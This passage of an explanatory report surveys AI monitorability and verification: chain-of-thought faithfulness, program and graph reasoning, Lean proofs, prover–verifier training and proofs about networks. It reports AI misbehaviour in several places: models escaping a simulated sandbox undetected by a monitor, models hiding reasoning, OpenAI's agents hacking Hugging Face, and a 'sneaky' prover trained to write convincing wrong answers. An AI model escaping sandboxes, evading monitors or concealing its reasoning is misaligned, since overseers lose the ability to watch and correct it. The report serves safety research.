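AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI now estimates Astra can solve 40-minute mathematics problems without written reasoning, compared with 6-minute problems for the best model it had tested before.

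Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

In another test, models were asked to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the runs it did not refuse. Earlier models stayed below 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused 64 per cent of its runs across the whole test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

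Davies and Bearman summarise what other developers have disclosed. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning text than Claude Mythos Preview when given the most effective prompt. In its recent audits, Anthropic consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it found the reasoning legible and informative. At equal lengths, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

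Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to keep as much information as possible about their output in the chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it through compression or pressure from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models whose monitorability had not been degraded.

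### Five disclosures

After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman argue that developers should publish enough information for others to see whether such monitors still work. They scored 21 possible disclosures, chose five, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same marks for what they already publish.

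| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average readability score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests, before and after post-training | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor | Partial |
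| Uplift | How much the reasoning improves detection over actions alone | Full |

Access matters most for verification, because outsiders can't repeat the other measurements without the raw text. Davies and Bearman conclude that all five indicators are feasible because at least one developer has reported each. That is a little optimistic, since developers have only partly disclosed four of the five, and their results are hard to compare because they use different tests.

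Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Details of the model's architecture could leak. Each company may also be reluctant to pay for preserving readable reasoning if its competitors don't. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and embedded evaluators. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluation group METR under agreed terms.

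Restricting access might also protect the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing it to all users could push developers to train it to look safe, which could make it less informative.

Davies and Bearman also discuss a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues to track "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. If each layer counts as one step, this depth would be 48 for the ordinary model in the earlier example and 192 for the looped version. Tracking it would reveal a risky change in architecture even if the chain of thought still looked normal, but it wouldn't show how well the model used the extra depth.

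Publishing bad results doesn't oblige a developer to act on them. OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, drew criticism, and released the model anyway. It says it won't let monitorability fall past a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it gives no figure for that limit.

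## Reasoning written as programs and machine-checked proofs

A chain of thought can influence a model's answer without determining it. Some researchers avoid this problem by having the model write its reasoning as a program or a formal statement, which a separate tool then runs or checks. The tool always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone can repeat that step. But the model still has to translate the question into formal terms, and the tool can't check whether the translation is right.

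### Running the reasoning

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced this design as a way to make explanations faithful. Two other teams had models write Python programs at about the same time, mainly to improve accuracy. In one word problem, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and Rob takes 2 hours. How many minutes does Royce take? With an ordinary chain of thought, the model muddled hours with minutes and answered 120. In the new design, it wrote a short program:

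1. minutes_rob = 2 × 60
2. minutes_royce = minutes_rob × 2 + 40
3. answer = minutes_royce

A Python interpreter ran the program and returned 280, which is correct. The program is a faithful explanation because running it produced the answer. But if the model had failed to convert the hours to minutes and written "minutes_rob = 2", the interpreter would have returned 44 without raising an error, and the program would have been an equally faithful explanation of a wrong answer.

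The model also writes comments in plain English, such as the sub-question that each line answers. The interpreter ignores these comments, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The model could write in a comment that the next line converts hours to minutes when it doesn't, and a user who can't read Python would miss the mistake.

The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model on four of the ten datasets.

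| Task | Chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Working out dates | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 72.5% | 63.0% |

The solver accounts for much of the success. When the researchers removed it and had the model work out its program's result itself, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 percentage points.

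General knowledge is harder to cover this way, because the solver works from whatever facts the model supplies. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but it wrongly stated in its reasoning that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Human raters judged the reasoning fully correct for only 66.7 per cent of the right answers on StrategyQA, compared with over 90 per cent on mathematics problems. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step is "still opaque".

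The guarantee in *Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, holds only if the translation is correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that a small translation error can severely affect the result, and that lost information can make a problem unsolvable. Some systems translate the question several times and take a majority vote. That should help with random errors, but not if the model misreads the question the same way every time. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logical constraints to allow for translation errors. This may recover some answers, but presumably weakens the guarantee.

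### Executable graphs

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning as graphs. For arithmetic, each node is either a number or an operation on other nodes. In the shingling problem, one node would multiply 2 by 60, another would double the result, and a third would add 40. Software calculates the nodes in order and takes the last one as the answer.

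The models first learned to imitate example graphs. GPT-4o wrote the examples for the arithmetic tasks. The models then practised by writing 16 graphs for each question. For arithmetic, the software gave 2 points for a valid graph and up to 3 for the answer, with partial credit for answers within 20 per cent of the correct value. It also gave points for intermediate values that matched the example graph, to discourage shortcuts. In a test on one model, removing this reward barely changed accuracy.

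The next table gives average accuracy for four models with 2 to 4 billion weights. The first results column is for models rewarded for right answers after free-form reasoning, and the second is for models trained to imitate written solutions.

| Task | Free-form, rewarded | Free-form, imitated | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered school mathematics (GSM8k+) | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| Generated arithmetic problems (iGSM) | 32% | 49% | 59% |
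| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 61% | 40% | 19% |
| Science proofs (Entailment) | 0% | 4% | 13% |
| Logic proofs (ProofWriter) | 10% | 48% | 61% |

The two proof tasks count an answer as correct only if the whole proof matches a reference. The free-form rewards did not include this requirement, so the comparison on these tasks favours graphs. On competition mathematics, graphs scored 42 points lower than rewarded free-form reasoning. Senatorov and colleagues partly attribute this to memorisation, since the models had probably seen many of these problems in training. Another likely reason is that many competition problems don't reduce to a short series of calculations.

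Most failures came from choosing the wrong operation or formula, and relatively few from badly formed graphs. So the main difficulty is again translating the question.

GSM8k+ changes the meaning of the arithmetic symbols so that models can't rely on remembered answers. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so if 3 cars are in a car park and 2 more arrive, the expected answer is 3 instead of 5. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to write their own answer after the graph. Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44.3 per cent of the time, but its written answers were right only 0.2 per cent of the time, and 42.0 per cent of them were correct under the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The model often wrote a good graph for the new rules and then answered by the old ones. Senatorov and colleagues think the model had memorised the answers, though it may just have done ordinary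 arithmetic.

This does no harm if software runs the graph, because nobody uses the model's own answer. But it shows that a correct graph can be an inaccurate description of how the model reaches an answer.

### When the model gives the final answer

Many systems ask a model to fill in a checklist and then let the same model make the decision. Developers expect that a doctor or teacher who disagrees with the checklist can edit it and change the outcome. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with 12 models on four tasks where a fixed rule determines the decision.

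Suppose a chemistry rubric has three items worth 2, 3 and 3 points. The model marks all three as true and gives a grade of 8. If a teacher changes the second item to false, the grade should fall to 5. If the model still gives 8, it isn't basing its grade on the rubric.

The researchers calculated two scores. Let M be the checklist, C(M) the decision that the rule gives, and Y the model's decision, with asterisks marking the versions after an edit:

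- self-consistency = share of cases where C(M) = Y
- strong faithfulness = share of cases where C(M) = Y and C(M\*) = Y\*

On three of the four tasks, the second score was about 20 percentage points lower than the first on average. Qwen3-235B had the largest drop, on a task where models traced a short Python function step by step and then gave its output. The model's output matched its own trace 74 per cent of the time, but it passed the stricter test only 16 per cent of the time. This is probably because a model good at coding can work out the output from the function and ignore the edited trace.

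Models were also more likely to follow edits that introduced mistakes than edits that corrected them. This is worrying because an expert who edits a checklist is usually correcting a mistake. But some of the difference may arise because the researchers could test corrections only on questions where the model had got the checklist wrong, and those questions may have been harder.

Telling models to treat the edited text as the ultimate truth gave mixed results. For Qwen3-8B, the instruction raised strong faithfulness from 52 to 63 per cent on chemistry grading but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking. Training the model to follow edits raised the grading score to 73 per cent, but the fact-checking score was 29 per cent.

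A more effective remedy was to have the model pass the checklist to a program that applied the rule. The gap between the two scores then fell below 3 points in most of the cases tested. The model only had to copy the checklist, although some small models still made mistakes. Developers who want an expert's corrections to count should therefore let software compute the decision. If the model computes it, the checklist may influence the result without controlling it, much like free-text reasoning.

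Senatorov and colleagues ran the same test with their graph-trained models writing their own answers. Average strong faithfulness was between 40 and 52 per cent on three tasks and zero on GSM8k+, so their conclusion that the models tend to rely on their graphs is too strong.

### How Lean checks a proof

Running a program answers one question, while a proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check.

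Suppose h is a proof of "if P, then Q" and p is a proof of P. In Lean, the expression "h p" is a proof of Q. To check it, Lean confirms that h requires a proof of P and that p is one. If p instead proved a different statement, R, Lean would reject the expression. Lean checks even a very long proof through many small steps like this one.

A small program called the kernel checks each proof using a fixed set of rules. Other parts of Lean can search for proof steps, and an AI model can write the whole proof, but the kernel must still accept it and will reject it if it contains a logical mistake. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel and the axioms, which are the assumptions the proof starts from, rather than the AI. A bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, so programmers have also written independent checkers.

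Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes how AI has changed the way people use Lean. People no longer have to write the code themselves, and some researchers now use a Lean proof to claim a theorem before writing an explanation others can follow.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result of October 2026 shows how large the gap between certainty and understanding can be. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied when at least one of the three is in its named position. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number.

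In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no algorithm can escape this kind of growth. More precisely, there is some number δ above zero such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n switches in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), is roughly

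exp(n / √log n)

As n increases, √log n grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Fortnow and Gasarch titled their *Computational Complexity* post on the announcement "The Exponential Time Refutation".

Lean had checked OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but people still found it hard to understand. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead an outside effort to understand and verify the work, and that he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team produced a clearer one before the release and planned a proof that people could read in full. A month after OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted refutations, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that a simpler one was available.

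A readable proof explains why the theorem is true, but not how the model found it. The Lean file would be the same whether the model had reasoned systematically, made a lucky guess or adapted somebody else's idea. Checking the proof therefore can't settle the dispute over another of OpenAI's results, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reports that Lean certification of the result "all but guarantees its correctness". It also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies the allegation.

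How the proof was found matters a great deal for assigning credit or judging whether the model's approach would work on other problems, but not for knowing whether the theorem is true. Proving how the network itself will behave is a separate task.

### Reading the formal statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used them to represent a bank balance could prove that no customer is ever overdrawn.

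Statements about algorithms leave more room for such mistakes, because someone has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. If the definition let whoever writes an algorithm choose its step count, anyone could prove that 3-SAT takes one step, and the kernel would accept the proof. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, another post by the *Computational Complexity* bloggers, calls the subject "very messy to formulate technically".

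In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result. He found that it correctly expresses a refutation of ETH, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. The Lean check therefore confirms that ETH is false, but not the running-time bound given in the paper.

Szeider also worked out how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm saves any time. The version that achieves the paper's bound tries every setting if the puzzle has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules), and no computer could store a puzzle that large. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about growth as n becomes arbitrarily large, but it does mean that the result doesn't enable computers to solve these puzzles quickly.

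### Training models to be easy to check

Most AI answers don't come with a formal proof, so a person has to read the solution and judge it. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues studied how training affects how easily people can do this (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

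The researchers then trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, plays one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for convincing but incorrect solutions.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a new verifier and repeat the process.

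Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. Contractors got faster and better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small model had served as the judge in training. The final helpful solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training, and were correct much more often.

They were still less accurate than solutions from the model rewarded only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The results also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

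Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets someone check whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model found it. They suggest that developers could reduce the legibility tax by letting the model reason however works best and then write a separate proof that its answer is correct. The ETH result came about similarly. The AI's accuracy didn't suffer, but experts had to spend time rewriting the proof. With executable graphs, by contrast, the model reasons in the checkable format itself, so any weakness in the format affects accuracy, as it probably did on competition mathematics.

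### Medical, legal and ethical judgements

These methods work best where people agree on what counts as a correct answer, as they do in some parts of medicine and law. Suppose a hospital refers patients urgently if they have at least two of three signs: high fever, confusion and low blood pressure. Software can apply this rule perfectly, and if a doctor corrects the checklist, the decision will change accordingly. But somebody has to judge whether the patient is confused when translating the case into the program's terms. The software can't check that judgement, or whether the rule suits this patient.

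In law, a program could calculate a filing deadline from the relevant dates. It couldn't settle whether a driver took reasonable care by storing "reasonable care = true", because that may be the point the two sides dispute. A formal argument would still show the court which premise the decision depends on.

Ethical questions are harder because people often disagree about the basic premises. Lean could confirm that a conclusion follows from the principle that doctors should always maximise the number of lives saved, but someone who rejects that principle would have no reason to accept the conclusion. The proof would mainly show where people disagree.

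Prover–verifier training also has this problem, because it needs known right answers. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing a small verifier, the prover could learn to do so with fewer than 20 per cent of its answers correct. Further rounds of training made the verifier harder to fool, but they relied on an answer key. Without one, developers would have to reward whatever persuades the verifier, and the prover could learn to write arguments that are plausible but wrong. Medicine has an advantage, because later tests or a patient's recovery can sometimes show whether a diagnosis was right.

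The experiments with checklists and graphs provide little direct evidence about such decisions. Somov and colleagues used a doctor's checklist to explain why their work matters, but their experiments covered chemistry grading, fact-checking, claims about tables and short programs. Senatorov and colleagues say their graphs may not suit open-ended or qualitative reasoning.

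## Proofs about what a trained network will do

Researchers can also prove properties of a trained network itself. They have proved which input features determine a prediction, that small changes to an image cannot alter the label the network gives it, and that a small transformer is right on at least a stated share of its inputs. Such a proof covers every input in its range, including ones nobody has tested. So far, these proofs work only for small networks or narrow properties, and researchers must first state the property mathematically.

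### Inputs that guarantee the answer

Suppose a model outputs 1 when (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ is true, and the input is (1, 1, 0). The output is 1, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 guarantee this whatever x₃ is. Neither value is enough alone. Together they form an abductive explanation, a set of input values that guarantees the output and contains nothing unnecessary. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gives the definition in symbols. For a model f and an input x, a set of inputs H is an abductive explanation if

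f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on H

and no smaller set inside H has this property.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes how to find one with a solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. The method starts with every input fixed, then tries to free them one at a time:

1. Free x₁. Can the output be 0 if x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0? Yes, at (0, 1, 0), so x₁ stays fixed.
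2. Free x₂. Can the output be 0 if x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0? Yes, at (1, 0, 0), so x₂ stays fixed.
3. Free x₃. Can the output be 0 if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1? No, so x₃ drops out.

The solver runs one check per input, though each check can be hard if the model is large. The result may depend on the order in which the inputs are checked. At (1, 1, 1), starting with x₁ leaves only x₃ = 1, while starting with x₃ leaves x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Both are valid explanations, and finding the shortest one takes more computation.

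Even readable models can benefit from such proofs. A decision tree for the same formula might test x₃, then x₁, then x₂. The path for (1, 1, 0) has three conditions, but x₃ = 0 isn't needed to guarantee the answer. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) cites results that show the number of unnecessary conditions can grow with the number of features, and concludes that even the best small trees need explaining.

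For an image network, a guarantee that holds "whatever the other inputs are" would have to cover pictures of pure noise. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) therefore lets pixels outside the explanation change only within a small radius, and uses a neural network verifier to check whether the label can change. The explanation then depends on the radius, and if no change within that radius can alter the label, the shortest explanation contains no pixels.

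### The case against Shapley scores

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have used abductive explanations to criticise SHAP, which scores each input by its average effect over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists several ways the scores can go wrong. For example, a relevant input can get a score of zero, or an irrelevant input can get a larger score than a relevant one.

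Adding one input to the earlier formula produces the second kind of error. Suppose the model is (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR x₄, the case being explained is (1, 1, 1, 0), and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The only abductive explanation is x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1, so x₄ is irrelevant. But the exact Shapley values are 0.23 for each of the first three inputs and −0.27 for x₄, so x₄ looks the most important. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals can occur in true-or-false functions with any number of inputs.

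The critics think the cause is a rule borrowed from game theory, where any group of players may form a team. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of inputs should not count when scoring a prediction, and calls Shapley-based explanation "fundamentally flawed".

As with the earlier criticisms of SHAP, a defender can reply that the score measures something other than relevance, since learning that x₄ is 0 makes an output of 1 much less likely when the other inputs are unknown. Relevance has its own weakness, because it is all or nothing. An input counts as relevant even if it could change the output only in some absurd combination, and an input that usually matters can count as irrelevant, as x₄ does here.

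It is less clear how often such reversals occur in real models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves which functions are affected to later research. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) mentions proposals to combine the two approaches.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An abductive explanation covers one prediction. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how accurate whole models are, and used the proofs to measure how well they understood the models. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

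Each model's attention head gives larger numbers more weight, then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average. In the list 20, 20, 21, 20, the 21 therefore gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53 per cent, of the attention, which is enough to make it the most likely output.

The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. This gives the exact figure but requires no understanding of the model, and it quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy.

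One shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Suppose the list is 40, 5, 9, 12. The head's output is a weighted average, so if the model is right when the two middle places both contain 5 and when they both contain 9, it is also right when they contain one of each. A still shorter proof uses the finding that numbers well below the largest get little attention. It groups these numbers together and assumes that the model copies whichever one would do the most harm to its answer.

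The next table gives averages over the 151 models. The last column is roughly how many separate values the proof has to get by measurement because the explanation doesn't supply them.

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

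The proof with three different numbers is about 4 million times shorter than running the model on every list, and it lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Grouping the small numbers makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The models are equally accurate throughout. The guarantee falls because a list must be counted as wrong whenever the proof can't rule out a mistake.

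### Why a short, tight proof is evidence of understanding

Most tests of an explanation remove the parts of the network it leaves out, or replace them with average values. Gross and colleagues' proofs instead set those parts to whatever values would lower accuracy most, so a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If someone claimed that the models copy the first number in the list, a short proof based on this claim would have to assume worst-case values for nearly everything the attention head does, and could guarantee almost no accuracy.

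A proof's length matters as well as the tightness of its guarantee, because running the network on every possible input list gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues found some direct evidence for the connection. Several of their proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Across the 151 models, proofs of the same kind gave tighter guarantees where this approximation was more accurate. The relationship was moderate, accounting for 41 per cent of the variation for the type of proof where it was clearest.

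A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because it can result from poor algebra even when the explanation of the model is right. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of y + (−y), where y is 0 or 1. Taking the worst case of each term separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, although the sum is always 0. Gross and colleagues avoided some errors of this kind by moving the shared part of two terms into one place before taking the worst case. Without that step, the guarantee in the last row of the table falls from 70 to 35 per cent, even though the explanation of the model is the same.

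Other researchers have applied the method to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as rotations of a shape. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that earlier accounts of these networks left much of their structure unexplained. Its own account led to good guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the failures were networks that the account didn't fit, so in this case a failed proof often did point to a wrong explanation.

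An explanation of a network can easily have a gap that goes unnoticed, as happened with transformers trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), a well-known account of these transformers gave an algorithm people could follow but never explained how the MLP carries out its part. Later researchers described the MLP by listing its output for every input. The list was accurate, but it was as long as what it described, so it would not have shortened a proof.

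### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues say that a key obstacle to larger proofs is the build-up of small, unexplained errors. An explanation usually leaves out many tiny effects that look like noise. These tend to cancel in practice, but without a reason why they must, a proof has to cover the case where they all add up in the worst direction.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how this happens from layer to layer:

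error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After ten layers the bound is more than 100, though the true error might be close to 0.1.

The problem appeared even in the one-layer models. The last number in the list has a direct route to the output that bypasses the attention head and hardly affects the answer. One proof simplified this route and guaranteed 63 per cent accuracy. With a cruder bound on the error from the simplification, the guarantee fell to 0.0003 per cent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists.

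People also had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to generate them, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe several layers. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 per cent, while increasing the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only a fifth. That should make proofs tighter, though not yet tight enough for the whole model.

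### How large a network can be

Neural network verifiers try to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a given range. They don't need an explanation of how the network computes that output. The most common property is local robustness, which for an image classifier means that no change to an image within a set limit alters the label the network gives it.

Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how these bounds become too loose. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each result lies between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the simplest method gives bounds of −4 and 4 for the total. But the total is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. A user who needs it to stay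 below 3 would get a false alarm.

Better methods keep track of how the values depend on each other. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, such as a particular neuron being active or inactive, and check each separately. This eventually gives a definite answer for the common type of network built from ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero. But the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

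In the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 18 questions were about it, and the easiest allowed changes to just one pixel. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 weights, less than 1/100,000 of the number in Steerling-8B, and classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

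Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. In one comparison on small photographs, a wider network raised accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent. But the share of images with a correct label that the verifier could prove robust fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent, partly because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image more than twice as often.

Transformers are especially hard to verify because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, say that research on verifying them is at "a very early stage". Their method gave tighter bounds than an earlier one on most of 1,400 tests, but the models were small classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language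 Models* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that progress in bounding methods will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics chips, which nearly halved the peak memory on each. But this method used looser bounds inside the divided layers, and in a six-layer network these differed from the single-chip bounds by about 750. A second method stored the weights in pieces and reassembled them when needed. It left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by only 34 to 39 per cent.

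A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but someone who reads "proved" has to trust the verifier's code. AI now writes some of that code. Claude Code produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs in mathematics.

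### Verifying explanations of larger models

Verifiers can also test the explanations that other methods produce. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to check whether an image network and a circuit extracted from it can give outputs that differ by more than a set tolerance on any input in a whole range. Circuits chosen by testing only a sample of inputs stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the image, while circuits chosen with the verifier were guaranteed to stay within the tolerance across the range.

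They also warn against a common test of whether a circuit is as small as possible, which is to remove each part in turn and check whether the output changes. Suppose three parts of a network compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again, and the output is 1 when an odd number of these values are 1. Removing any one part changes the output, so all three seem necessary. But the two copies of x₁ always cancel, so the first part alone gives the same answers.

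Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models, including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They first tested whether the 20 most active features stay the same when the wording changes. In one example, a slight rewording replaced features about cultivating a pathogen with features about workplace culture. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the overlap between the lists to 0.27 (1 means identical) in the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder. The other models and tools scored between 0.37 and 0.70.

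Some of this instability comes from the language model, since GPT-2's next word changed for 21 per cent of the one-word edits. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated an upper bound on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the real activation across a region of similar activations. Taking this bound into account during training reduced it by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive a rewording.

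These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Because verifiers can't yet follow a range of inputs through the full model, Ladner and Althoff built each region from activations they had observed. A rewording they didn't try could produce an activation outside that region. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do similar work on attention. They prove, for example, that the most heavily weighted positions stay the same under a limited set of changes.

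### Probabilities instead of worst cases

A language model has too many possible inputs to run them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Small errors would then add up more slowly, but there would no longer be a strict guarantee.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead aims for rigorous upper limits on the probability of a rare kind of bad output. Such a limit could be useful for a model that nobody can verify completely. But it has to be very low for a popular product, since a failure rate of one in a million still allows 1,000 failures in a billion answers. Someone who searches for bad prompts could also cause failures far more often than the average rate.

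### Stating what should be proved

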